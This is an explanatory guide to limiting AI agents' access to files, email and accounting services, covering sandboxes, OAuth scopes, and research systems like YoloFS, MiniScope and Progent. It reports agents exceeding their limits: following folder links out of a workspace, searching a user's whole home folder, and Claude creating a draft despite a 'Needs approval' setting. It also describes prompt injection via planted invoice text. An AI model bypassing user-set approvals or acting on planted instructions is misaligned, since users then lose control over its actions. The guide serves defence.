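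A sandbox can also be too tight for the task. Zhong and colleagues found that a poor fit between sandbox and task contributed to 41 of their 290 reports. When a sandbox blocks a command, many products offer to run the command again outside it, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off altogether. A working folder that contains everything the task needs should lead to fewer such offers.

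### Synced folders and links

Giving an agent access to a synced folder can let it change files on colleagues' computers. The six Windows folders may also be synced, since Microsoft notes that users may have redirected them. OneDrive, for example, can move Documents and Desktop into its own synced folder. Pausing the sync program while the agent works gives the user time to check the changes, but any mistakes the user hasn't fixed will upload when syncing resumes.

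Folder links can also extend an agent's access, but less visibly. The developer who lost 48,000 files discovered that a link inside a test copy can lead back to the live files. Whether the agent can follow such a link depends on what the product checks. Suppose the working folder contains a link called "Suppliers" that points to the shared drive, and the agent tries to change a file through it. If the product checks only the written path, it allows the change because that path is inside the working folder. If the operating system instead checks the permissions of the folder where the file is actually stored, it can block the change.

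Codex on Windows appears to take the second approach. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* that Codex works out where links lead before it sets permissions, and that its sandbox account starts with no permission to write anywhere. An attempt to delete live files through a link should therefore fail, though the agent may still be able to read them.

Approving an agent's request can let it follow a link out of its working folder. Zhong and colleagues gave agents simple file tasks, some of which involved links leading outside the project, and their test software approved every request for permission. Codex completed all of the tasks with links, and Claude Code completed 95%. Users are less likely to copy a link unnoticed if they copy individual documents into the working folder instead of a whole tree of folders.

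### Computer use goes around the folder grant

Anthropic warns that neither Cowork's folder limits nor its deletion prompt covers computer use. Instead, the user approves one program at a time, and those approvals determine which files the agent can reach. A calculator gives it very little access, but Finder or File Explorer would in effect give it the whole disk, because these programs can open any folder. Excel comes close, since its "Open" window can also browse the disk.

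Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that Claude tries a connector first, then a browser, then the screen. Claude is therefore likely to start using the screen when a task involves an old accounting program with no connector. When Claude asks to use a new application, the user can tell that the task is about to go beyond the folder limits.

Anthropic blocks investment and cryptocurrency programs by default and lets users block others. It trains Claude to avoid modifying or deleting files during computer use, but says this training isn't absolute. An approved program can also open one the user hasn't approved. For example, if Claude clicks a link in an approved email program, the page may open in Chrome when Chrome isn't approved. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing that window, but it can't stop the link from opening. The safest choice for the firm's job is to leave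 computer use switched off. Anthropic doesn't offer it on Team and Enterprise plans.

OpenAI's *Computer Use* warns that an agent operating other programs can cause effects outside the workspace, although its file edits and typed commands still follow the sandbox's limits. The agent can't operate terminal programs, where it could type commands that avoid the sandbox, and it can't approve the computer's own security prompts. If the user chooses "Always allow" for a program, that permission remains after the task ends. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* says users can remove it in Settings > Computer use.

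Windows has the advantage that its agents click and type in a separate session under their own account, so the folder setting should apply to clicks as well as commands. By default, these agents can use any program installed for all users of the computer. To keep an agent out of the accounting program, the owner can install that program for only one person.

### Sorting the 1,200 shared files

Suppose the four-person firm's 1,200 files are on a shared drive with 30,000 others, including payroll, contracts and an exported backup of the accounts. Giving the agent access to the whole drive is the quickest way to start, but it exposes 26 times as many files as the job needs.

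If an agent can reach the whole drive, a command run one folder too high could delete the contracts, and the sync program would then remove them from three colleagues' computers. The agent could also delete the backup, which is on the same drive. An agent that can't find an order might search the payroll folder for it. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent that was asked to find a file in its project searched the user's entire home folder. Someone could also plant instructions in an invoice to make the agent search the payroll folder.

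To follow the procedure, the owner first asks colleagues to stop editing the folder for an afternoon. The owner then copies the 1,200 files into a new local folder called "Sorting", and the 300 invoices and the order list into another called "Invoices to enter". The owner runs a separate session for each folder, because sorting doesn't require email or the accounts and entering invoices doesn't require the other files. If the firm has linked its cloud storage through a connector, the owner must switch the connector off for both sessions, or the agent can still reach the originals online.

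The owner might first run the agent on 50 files and check where they end up. After the full run, it is worth comparing the number of files with the number before. If there were 1,200 files before and 1,199 after, the agent probably gave two files the same name.

Putting the sorted files back is awkward because copies usually lack the originals' version history and sharing settings, and colleagues' saved links still lead to the old locations. The owner could have the agent list every old and new location, then apply the same moves to the originals. This preserves the history, but it lets software change the live files, which working on a copy was meant to avoid. For a small firm, sharing the sorted copy and keeping the old folder as read-only for a month is probably simpler.

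### A file system that holds changes back

The working copy is clumsy because an ordinary file system, the part of the operating system that stores and finds files, applies each change immediately. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system, YoloFS, that in effect gives the agent a working copy automatically. It sits between the agent and the disk, so it detects what a command does to the files, however the command is written.

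YoloFS puts every change an agent makes in a holding area and leaves the real files as they were. The agent sees the folder as though the changes had been applied. At the end, the user gets a list of files added, modified, deleted and renamed, and accepts or discards the changes. The agent cannot accept them. Renaming a file doesn't copy its contents, so sorting 1,200 large files would take little extra space.

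YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed. If the agent renamed two invoices to "Harlow March" and the second overwrote the first, the list of changes should include a deletion, even though the job didn't call for any. The agent could then return to the previous snapshot and try again.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS controls access to sensitive folders in advance. The user can allow access to a folder, deny it, make the folder read-only, or have YoloFS ask before any access or only before changes. Subfolders follow the same rule unless they have their own. Each prompt shows the file's name and whether the agent is trying to read or change it, which is easier to judge than a line of code. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

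The researchers tested YoloFS on eleven commands that sounded routine but did hidden damage, such as a "formatter" that deleted documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks and asked first in the other. With YoloFS, the real files were intact at the end of all eleven. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the damage as a normal part of the job, including when a script deleted the source files after copying them elsewhere. A user would have had to catch these three in the final list, but no real users took part in the test.

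The projects had at most 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot. One bad deletion among 1,200 legitimate moves is harder for an owner to spot.

A second test used 112 simple tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, to see whether the protection got in the way.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Approvals needed per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
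| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of approvals for Claude Code without making it less successful. Codex did just as well with its ordinary sandbox, so the main reason to use YoloFS is that it can reverse changes. Accepting changes to more than 100,000 files took only 3.5 seconds longer than working without it.

The firm can't easily use YoloFS yet, because it runs only on Linux and works with programming agents. Designers of office products could still borrow the idea of showing people how their files would change and applying nothing until they accept. This works for files because the computer can hold a change before applying it, but it can't take back an email that an agent has already sent to a supplier.

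## Limiting what an agent can do in email and business accounts

The four-person firm can give an agent a copy of a folder, but it can't easily give it a copy of a mailbox or a set of accounts. The agent works on the live records and sends emails that can't be recalled, so the firm has to limit the agent's permissions before the job starts. How much the firm can limit them depends on which scopes the email and accounting services offer and which of those the agent's product requests.

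### What happens when the owner connects an account

Connecting a Gmail account to an agent takes five steps, and the owner sees only the first three.

1. The owner clicks "Connect", and the product sends the browser to Google with a description of the access it wants. The product's designers chose these scopes.
2. The owner signs in on Google's own page, so the agent's company never receives the password. Google then shows a consent screen with the requested rights.
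3. The owner accepts or refuses, often without being able to pick individual rights. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, a user who leaves out some of the Google permissions has to try again and choose "Select all". The user can connect fewer Google apps, but must approve every permission for each one.
4. Google sends the product a code, which the product exchanges for two tokens. A token is a string of characters that works like a key, because software that presents it gets the rights the owner granted. The access token soon expires. The refresh token lets the product obtain new access tokens, which, as *Access Token Lifetime* explains, it can do behind the scenes without the user.
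5. When the agent makes a tool call, the product attaches the access token. Google checks that the token covers the operation and carries it out in the owner's name.

Google can check whether the token includes the right to send mail, but not whether the owner wanted a particular email, so the token that sends the email about the twelve boxes can also send one the owner never asked for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that holding a credential is not the same as having authority for each action.

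An email from a user's account carries the user's name whether the user or an agent sent it. The service's records may not show which one did, because services often log an agent's action exactly as if the user had taken it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025). The paper recommends tokens that identify both the user and the agent.

### Where scopes are broader than the task

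Gmail's official list has no scope for one folder, one correspondent or one month of mail. Google describes the main choices as follows:

- `gmail.readonly` lets an app view all messages and the mailbox settings.
- `gmail.send` lets it send email, but not read any.
- `gmail.compose` lets it manage drafts and also send email.
- `gmail.modify` lets it read, write and send, and rules out only permanent deletion that bypasses the trash.

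Gmail also has narrower scopes for add-ons, which are programs that run inside Gmail. These scopes apply only while the user is interacting with the add-on, so they don't suit an agent that works by itself.

ChatGPT requests the `gmail.modify` permission, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (August 2026). An account owner who wants ChatGPT to send a dozen emails therefore also lets it read years of correspondence.

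QuickBooks Online, an accounting service, has even less selective permissions. Intuit's *Learn about scopes* lists a single scope for accounting data, which lets apps both read and update it, and a separate scope for payment processing. It lists a read-only scope for the definitions of custom fields, but not for accounting data. An agent that only needs to look up an order therefore gets a token that also lets it change the order.

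Its competitor Xero recently divided up its scopes, and apps created since 2 March 2026 must use the narrower ones described in Xero's *Granular Scopes*. Invoices, payments and bank transactions used to share one scope and now have one each, according to Apideck's *Xero Scopes*. Some scopes also have read-only versions, such as `accounting.invoices.read`, listed by the integration company StackOne.

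Even the new invoice scope is too broad for the firm's job, because it covers purchase orders as well as supplier bills. If Harlow bills for twelve boxes and the order was for ten, the agent could change the order to match the bill, and the owner would see no discrepancy.

Apps created before March 2026 can keep Xero's broad scopes until September 2027. Xero adds new scopes to those the user has already granted, so approving the narrower ones doesn't remove the broad ones. An owner who connected an agent last year should probably disconnect and reconnect it once the product has switched to the narrower scopes.

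The table compares what the firm's job needs with what the scopes allow. It assumes that the shared files are in Google Drive and the invoices arrived by email.

| Task | Minimum rights | Rights the available scopes give |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 1,200 shared files | Move and rename files in one folder | Full Drive scope: change any file the account can edit |
| Read 300 invoices | Read messages from the firm's suppliers | Gmail: read all mail and the settings |
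| Find each supplier's record | Read supplier names | QuickBooks: read and change accounting data. Xero: read all customers and suppliers |
| Compare invoices with orders | Read purchase orders | QuickBooks: read and change accounting data. Xero: read orders, bills, sales invoices and credit notes |
| Enter the invoices | Create supplier bills | QuickBooks: read and change accounting data. Xero: create and change bills, orders, sales invoices and credit notes |
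| Draft emails about discrepancies | Save drafts | Gmail: save drafts and send to anyone |
| Send the emails | Send to the firm's suppliers | Gmail: send to anyone |

Drive has a narrower scope, `drive.file`, which covers only files that the user opens with the app or that the app creates. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* says that reviewers ask some developers to use it instead of broader access. It isn't sufficient for an agent that has to search a whole shared drive.

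Researchers have built systems that compute the minimum permissions for a task, but an owner using ordinary connectors has to work them out by hand and usually can't request them individually. The owner can still narrow the agent's access in some other ways.

### Read-only access

If a product requests only `gmail.readonly`, Google refuses any attempt to send mail, whatever the model does. ChatGPT's "Allow read actions" setting has a similar effect in ordinary use, because ChatGPT then asks before it changes anything. But OpenAI's software enforces that setting, and the token still allows sending, so a software fault or a careless click on an approval card could let an email through.

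In a firm that uses Google Workspace, the administrator can also refuse scopes. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* advises switching off every ChatGPT action that needs a refused scope. Refusing scopes works poorly when one scope combines several rights. If the administrator blocks `gmail.modify`, ChatGPT will probably lose the ability to read mail as well as send it.

Read-only access also does not protect confidentiality. Many mailboxes contain salary discussions, medical notes and password-reset messages, and an agent with `gmail.readonly` can read all of them.

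### Drafting without sending

An agent that only writes drafts saves most of the typing, and the owner still reads each email and checks the address before sending it. Gmail can't enforce this limit, because the permission that lets an app create drafts also lets it send email. The company that makes the agent sets the limit in its own product and can change it.

In August 2026, Anthropic began letting Claude's Gmail connector send, reply to and forward emails. Before then it could not send them, as 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* reported. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks for approval before each of these actions by default, except in automatic mode, where an automated check decides whether to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that this check can miss risky actions. A user who wants to approve every email can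 choose manual mode or, where the option exists, set the sending tool to "Always ask". Users can also switch off individual tools.

The firm can limit the agent to drafting, without relying on any setting, by not connecting its email. The agent writes the messages in a document, and the owner pastes them into Gmail. If 20 of the 300 invoices have discrepancies, the owner has to paste 20 short emails, a little extra work that is worth doing to keep the agent from holding an email token.

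### A separate account for the agent

Scopes limit what an app may do within an account, and the account's own rights limit it further. *OAuth Scopes*, from the accounting service Wave, states that a scope never grants more than the user already has. Even a broad scope such as `gmail.modify` is fairly harmless in a mailbox that contains only supplier invoices.

Anthropic recommends a dedicated Google account for Claude Tag, its product for team chat channels. The account starts with no access, and the firm using the agent shares with it only the folders and calendars the agent needs. Google's audit log also records the agent's activity under a separate identity, so the firm can tell whether the owner or the agent moved a file. The firm could do the same for a personal agent by creating an address such as invoices@, asking suppliers to send bills there, and connecting only that account.

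Google enforces this limit, so it holds even if the model follows its instructions incorrectly. The firm has to maintain another account and may have to pay for another subscription. Suppliers may also wonder about an email from an unfamiliar address. ChatGPT can now connect to several Google accounts, so an owner who adds the new account should disconnect the personal one. Otherwise, the agent can still use both.

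The approach may fail in accounting software because of the service's own rules. Xero has restricted roles, including one for people who only handle invoices, but only users with the Standard or Adviser role can connect an app, and the app then has the permissions of that role. Customers have complained about this on Xero's *User Role* suggestion page, where one explained that connecting a sales tool would mean giving salespeople full access to the accounts.

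A separate Xero user still helps somewhat. An app can reach payroll only if the person who connects it is a payroll administrator, and reports only if that person has access to them. The firm could create a Standard user without either permission and connect the agent through that account. The agent would then be unable to reach payroll or reports, and the narrower scopes would block it from payments.

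### Limits on spending and recipients

The owner might want to let an agent email only suppliers, or approve refunds only up to £50. No Gmail or QuickBooks scope limits recipients or amounts, so rules like these have to be enforced some other way.

Some products prohibit whole categories of action. For example, Claude's browser extension is not allowed to make purchases or financial transactions in any permission mode, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. This is useful, but the bank doesn't enforce it. A spending limit on the firm's payment card, or a bank rule that requires a second person to approve transfers, would apply no matter which program started the payment. If the firm's mail system lets an administrator restrict whom an account can email, the agent's separate account could be limited to the suppliers' addresses.

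Limits on an agent's total number of actions are harder to enforce. An agent that writes to Harlow 40 times about the same two boxes might pass a check on each email, because each one goes to an approved supplier about a real discrepancy. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems in this area. South suggests credentials that work for only a fixed number of operations. A token good for 25 emails would limit the damage even if nobody was watching, but Gmail's scopes don't include such a limit.

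### Disconnecting when the task ends

A connection usually stays open after the job is done because the refresh token keeps working, so the account owner can't rely on it to expire. Google cancels a refresh token after six months without use, according to Nango's *Google OAuth invalid grant token has been expired or revoked*. Xero allows 60 days, but the company that maintains the connection can renew the token before then. Apideck does this to keep idle connections from lapsing, according to its *Xero — Accounting API*.

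The owner can disconnect an agent in the agent's own settings or in the connected account. In ChatGPT, the "Disconnect" option in the settings for the app or plugin stops future access through that account. Claude has a similar button. The owner can also delete Claude's connections from the list of connected apps in the Google account. Removing an app there immediately invalidates all its tokens, so this is the better choice if the owner suspects that something has gone wrong.

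Disconnecting doesn't erase what the agent has already read. OpenAI says that conversations, saved files and memories remain, and Anthropic keeps retrieved data with the chat until the user deletes it. An owner who wants the invoices gone has to delete the chats too. After disconnecting, the owner has to go through the consent screen again for the next job, which takes a minute and shows whether the product now requests more access than before.

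### The two conditions for a harmful prompt injection

Anthropic's two conditions for a successful prompt injection are that the agent reads untrusted material and that it can do harm. Anthropic says attacks become "more difficult" if either condition is missing, but does not claim they become impossible.

A mailbox can meet both conditions by itself. Surapani and colleagues observe that the agent has permission to read the inbox, which also contains text written by strangers. With `gmail.modify`, the agent can read that text and send mail using the same token. The firm can separate reading from sending by splitting the work on supplier emails into two sessions.

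The session that reads the invoices has copies of the 300 invoices and the order list, but no connectors, browser or web access, so it can't email anyone, pay anyone or change a supplier's record. It produces a list of discrepancies. Planted text could still make it write down a wrong figure, so the owner compares each entry on the list with the invoice.

The session that writes to suppliers gets no untrusted content, only the checked list of supplier names, invoice numbers, and quantities ordered and billed. The list should contain only short entries like these, because whole sentences copied from an invoice would bring the untrusted text back in. The email addresses come from the firm's own records, not from the invoices.

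Gmail could enforce much of this separation if the product requested only `gmail.send`, which doesn't allow reading. If the product requires `gmail.modify`, the owner can switch off the tools that read mail, but then the separation depends on the product. Connecting a new account with an empty inbox would work better, at least until the suppliers reply and there is mail for the agent to read.

Splitting the job takes longer than letting one agent do everything, and the owner has to read 20 rows partway through. But the split protects the firm even if neither the owner nor Anthropic's scan of incoming content recognises a malicious document.

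### Tasks that run with nobody watching

A refresh token lets an agent read mail and update accounts on a schedule, at any hour. Each run also keeps the connection from expiring through disuse.

Anthropic advises users to start with low-risk scheduled tasks, such as summaries, and not to schedule anything that opens sensitive files, sends messages or makes purchases. It also tells them to review the results after each run and to pause tasks they no longer need. Under this advice, the firm could schedule the comparison of new invoices with orders, but not the emails. The agent would produce a list every Friday night, and the owner would check it on Monday and start the emails by hand.

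When new emails start a task in ChatGPT Work, the owner can restrict the task to certain senders or subjects, and OpenAI limits it to the connected account and its permissions. Restricting senders keeps most strangers from starting the task, but a message from a known supplier can still contain text that somebody else wrote. The task should therefore be allowed to do no more than the session that reads invoices. Pausing the task stops it from processing new emails, while disconnecting Gmail also stops the mailbox from being monitored.

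### Connectors set to "Always allow"

The label "Always allow" removes different protections in different products. In Cowork's automatic mode, Claude reviews each action for safety before it runs, except when the action uses a connector tool that the user has set to "Always allow" and the connector hasn't marked as destructive. A user who picks this setting to avoid prompts may not realise that it also switches off the automated check. A tool that sends email may not be marked as destructive, because sending an email destroys nothing.

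ChatGPT may offer "Always allow" on an approval card for a personal account. If the user selects it, ChatGPT carries out supported actions in future without asking. OpenAI doesn't offer this option to members of managed workspaces, or for actions that need an additional safety review. ChatGPT's broadest setting, "Allow all actions", isn't in the standard account-wide menu but may appear for an individual app or account.

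In Claude's browser extension, "Always allow" applies to a website. Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation, but it doesn't necessarily ask before clicking "Submit" on an accounting page where the account owner is signed in.

For the firm's job, the owner could reasonably choose "Always allow" for looking up orders, since they would learn nothing from approving 300 lookups. Tools that send email or change supplier records should stay on "Always ask". ChatGPT can apply different settings to two accounts connected to the same app, so the agent's own mailbox can have looser rules than the owner's.

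### Shared channels

An agent in a team chat can reveal private information even when nobody has attacked it and its reasoning is sound. South describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group channel. The agent can see salaries because the officer can, so it may include them in an answer that the whole channel reads. South notes that agents have no standard way to limit themselves to information that everyone in a channel is allowed to see.

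Claude Tag gives the agent its own accounts instead of a person's. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) explains that everyone in a channel gets the same access through Claude, including people who don't have that access themselves. For example, an employee without access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings allow it. Administrators can set each channel's access to suit its least-privileged member.

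For the four-person firm, this means sharing a folder with the agent's account only if the newest employee may read everything in it. The firm should also check where a new connection applies, because the first credential an administrator adds for a service is active in every workspace and channel as soon as it is saved. The form for Google sign-in also doesn't let the administrator choose scopes.

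Anthropic reports that the teams that benefit most grant broad access at first and reduce it later. That may suit a company whose administrators read audit logs. A small firm with nobody to monitor the agent is better off giving it access to one folder at first and adding others when the work requires them.

Anthropic also argued in June that a shared channel could never expose someone's private documents, because no personal credentials were involved. It has since let some organisations use personal connectors in channels, which weakens that guarantee. According to Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels*, colleagues can't use the owner's connector, but they can read whatever Claude posts with it. The owner can choose "Allow with review" to see every result before it appears. With "Allow", Claude holds back only results it flags as sensitive, and it might not flag a supplier's discount.

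Information can also leave a channel through the agent's memory. Anthropic explains that when a public channel becomes private, notes that Claude saved for the whole workspace while the channel was public stay in the shared notes. An owner who makes the finance channel private should therefore have those notes deleted.

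## Turning a user's wishes into rules that software enforces

The owner of the four-person firm might want an agent to email only the firm's own suppliers and never to change their bank details. OAuth scopes are too broad to express such limits, and the agent may fail to follow limits that appear only in the request. Researchers have therefore built software that turns a user's wishes into rules and blocks tool calls that break them.

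### Stating, deriving and enforcing a rule

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 such systems from 2024 to 2026. They separate three steps:

1. The user states a policy by writing a sentence, choosing an option such as "Always" or "Never", or filling in a structured rule. In five of the systems the user states nothing, and a model predicts the policy from the request and its context.
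2. The system derives an internal rule. "Only email our suppliers" might become a list of permitted addresses. An ordinary program can convert a menu choice, but free text usually needs a language model, which may misread it.
3. Software enforces the rule when the agent makes a tool call. In deterministic enforcement, a program compares the call with the rule, and the same call always gets the same answer. In model-based enforcement, another model judges the call. Its answer can vary, and planted text may influence it.

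Deterministic enforcement doesn't correct mistakes made in deriving the rule. If the list of allowed addresses includes a fraudster's, the program will let every email to the fraudster through.

Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 systems combined low user effort, formal rules (rules in a notation with a precise meaning) and deterministic enforcement. Of the twelve that kept user effort low, five enforced their rules deterministically and two others had formal rules. They also found that no system came with a proof that its enforcement code worked correctly, and that only six clearly let users change or revoke a policy later.

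### How five commercial agents applied their settings

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested Claude's chat, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They opened new accounts and granted access to a test mailbox or a local folder. They then tried tasks under each available setting, revoked the access, and checked whether the agent had lost it.

In Claude's chat, the researchers set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval" and asked for a draft. Claude created it without an approval prompt, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as needing no approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic.

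The inference was reasonable, since someone who asks for a draft presumably wants one, and a draft is easy to delete. But the user had chosen a setting that was supposed to make the software ask for approval. The only other choices were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so the user could not switch off the inferred approvals without losing the tool.

In Cowork, the researchers could not revoke a permission to read or delete files in a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions still had it when reopened. The only remedies they found were the operating system's controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

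ChatGPT's chat asked for permission before every action that had a permission setting, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and used Gmail there without asking. Codex had a visible option for automated review, which was off by default. Users could not choose which tools the review covered.

Some of these settings have since changed. ChatGPT now accepts approval in advance, and Claude has separate manual and automatic modes. The owner can use harmless data to test whether a setting works as described, since the description alone doesn't prove it. For example, they can set the agent to ask before drafting, request a draft and see whether an approval prompt appears. To check that removing access to a folder works, they can remove it, reopen the old session and ask for a list of the folder's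 files.

### MiniScope finds the smallest sufficient set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an ordinary program works out which permissions an agent needs. The agent submits a plan listing its tool calls, and the program finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers them.

MiniScope first ranks each service's scopes by what they allow. If scope B allows everything that scope A does and more, B ranks above A. MiniScope bases this ranking on the service's documentation because scope names can be misleading. In Google Calendar, `events.readonly` sounds broader than `events.public.readonly` but allows fewer operations.

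Picking the narrowest scope for each call doesn't always give the smallest total, because one scope may cover several calls. Suppose an accounting service offers these three scopes and the agent needs to read an order and a bill.

| Scope | Operations it allows | Lets the agent read an order | Lets the agent read a bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 4 | Yes | No |
| Bills | 5 | No | Yes |
| Matching | 6 | Yes | Yes |

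The narrowest scope for the order call is Orders, and the narrowest for the bill call is Bills. Their combined weight is 9, while Matching covers both calls with a weight of 6.

MiniScope treats this choice as an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Each scope v has a variable x(v), which is 1 if the agent gets the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. The objective is to minimise the total cost of the granted scopes:

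Σ cost(v) · x(v)

There is one constraint for each planned call:

Σ x(v) ≥ 1, adding up only the scopes that authorise that call

The constraint requires at least one granted scope to authorise the call. In the example, the program minimises 4·x(Orders) + 5·x(Bills) + 6·x(Matching). The order requires x(Orders) + x(Matching) ≥ 1, and the bill requires x(Bills) + x(Matching) ≥ 1. Granting only Matching satisfies both constraints with the lowest total, 6.

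Permissions the user granted earlier can change which ones MiniScope selects. If the user has already granted Orders, MiniScope fixes x(Orders) at 1 and selects the smallest addition to the total. Bills adds 5 and Matching adds 6, so it selects Bills, and the total is 9 instead of the 6 for Matching alone. The user can avoid this by clearing old permissions before a new job.

MiniScope then shows the user any new scopes, with a short description of each. The user can refuse them or allow them once, for the session or always. A separate checker compares every tool call with the granted scopes and attaches the real credentials only to permitted calls, so the agent never holds the credentials. If a planted instruction makes the agent add a deletion to its plan and the granted scopes don't cover deletion, the user sees a new permission request.

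Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model wrote for ten real services, including Gmail and Slack. For comparison, they gave several language models the same plans and scope lists. Commercial models chose the best set of scopes in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in 20–34%. Most of the commercial models' mistakes were requests for more access than the plan needed. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time.

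The evaluation also covered real connectors. At the time, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 operations, although its read-only features needed only 32. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. No real people took part, so this doesn't show whether people would understand what they were approving.

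MiniScope returns the smallest set of scopes that the agent's plan needs, but that plan may not be what the user wanted. It can also choose only from the scopes a service offers, so for QuickBooks it would return the single accounting scope even if the agent only had to look up one order. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a later version could also limit details such as a message's recipient, but they left this out because more detailed prompts might tire users.

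### Progent checks the details of each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe rules that can limit recipients and amounts. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions, and can specify what happens when it blocks a call. The firm's rules might look like this:

| Effect | Tool | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Read an order | Always |
| Allow | Create a bill | Amount is under £5,000 |
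| Allow | Send an email | Recipient is on the supplier list |
| Forbid | Update a supplier's record | Always |

Progent checks each call without using a language model. It applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. It would therefore stop an email to a stranger even though no rule forbids one. After blocking a call, Progent by default tells the agent why, so that the agent can continue with the rest of the job. It can instead stop the agent or consult the user.

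Few business owners would write such rules themselves. In the May 2026 version, a language model writes the first set from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent finds more information. For example, once the agent has looked up Harlow's address, the model might narrow the email rule to that address. But text planted in an invoice might lead the model to add an attacker's address instead.

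Progent guards against this by comparing the old rules, P, with the proposed ones, P′. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that P allows, the change is safe to apply automatically when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means that the old rules (P) already allowed every call the new rules (P′) allow. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would block. If it finds one, such as an email to the attacker, the change needs approval; otherwise, Progent applies the change. Planted text may mislead the language model, but it can't widen the agent's permissions without that approval.

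A person can review each change that would expand the agent's permissions, or the user can configure Progent to accept or refuse all such expansions. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions. Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when it accepted every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the first rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

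The first set of rules alone cut the success rate to 2.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to the clear goals in many of the test requests, so the figure may not hold for vaguer requests. They acknowledge that an ambiguous request could produce overly broad rules. The solver can't detect this because it has no earlier rules to compare the first set with.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and they still do. A £5,000 limit doesn't stop the agent from entering 1,540 instead of 1,450. Each rule also applies to only one call at a time, so 40 emails to Harlow would all pass.

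Michael and Roesner reviewed the August 2025 version of Progent and did not count it among the low-effort systems. The May 2026 version arguably has all three qualities they looked for, since a model writes the rules, the rules are formal and a program enforces them. Users still can't just switch it on in Cowork or ChatGPT. Developers can build Progent into an agent, and users can route some agents through it, but routing doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools.

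### Predicting what a user would allow

Software could also learn from a user's earlier decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 205 people in the United States. The researchers excluded two of them for invalid answers. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about which data it could share with tools. They could agree or refuse, permanently or just for that occasion. Five of the questions also included requests for data the assistant didn't need.

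The assistant's mistaken requests for unnecessary data made participants more cautious. When it made these requests as well as necessary ones, the share of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%, and the share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%. Participants saw fewer questions overall when the assistant made mistakes, so they had fewer chances to choose "always share". This may explain some of the first increase but not the second.

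When participants wrongly believed that the task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time.

The researchers then built a model to predict the permanent decisions. It combined a language model, which was given the user's earlier answers, with a method that finds people who answered similarly. Its predictions matched 85.1% of decisions overall. High-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of requests, leaving the user to decide the rest.

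Without a user's history, the model's accuracy was 66.9%. A program that always answered "allow" would have been right 69.3% of the time, because users had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, but it would also have granted everything users refused. Adding a user's history from one to four questions raised the model's accuracy to 77.7%.

Accuracy here means agreement with the user's choices, which may have been wrong. Nobody in the study made an appropriate choice for every piece of data, so a predictor that matched every choice would repeat people's oversharing. The study also covered only data sharing, and someone who lets an agent read invoices hasn't necessarily agreed to let it delete them.

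### Computing permissions for each task

Software can work out which permissions a task needs from the task's description, instead of predicting the user's preferences. Noyan (2026) tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task came with a list of which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or emailing someone outside the company.

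The system grants a permission only if the department is entitled to it, a trained model judges that the task needs it, and the permission does not form a forbidden combination with others. Noyan compared two candidates for the model on 100 tasks. One was a small model trained on the other 500 tasks, and the other was Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples.

| Result on 100 tasks | Small trained model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
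|---|---|---|
| Gave at least one unnecessary permission | 23% | 42% |
| Withheld at least one necessary permission | 21% | 11% |

Stricter settings granted fewer unnecessary permissions but blocked more legitimate work. Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. The share of tasks lacking a necessary permission had to be below 10%, and precision (roughly the share of granted permissions that tasks needed) had to be at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings tested.

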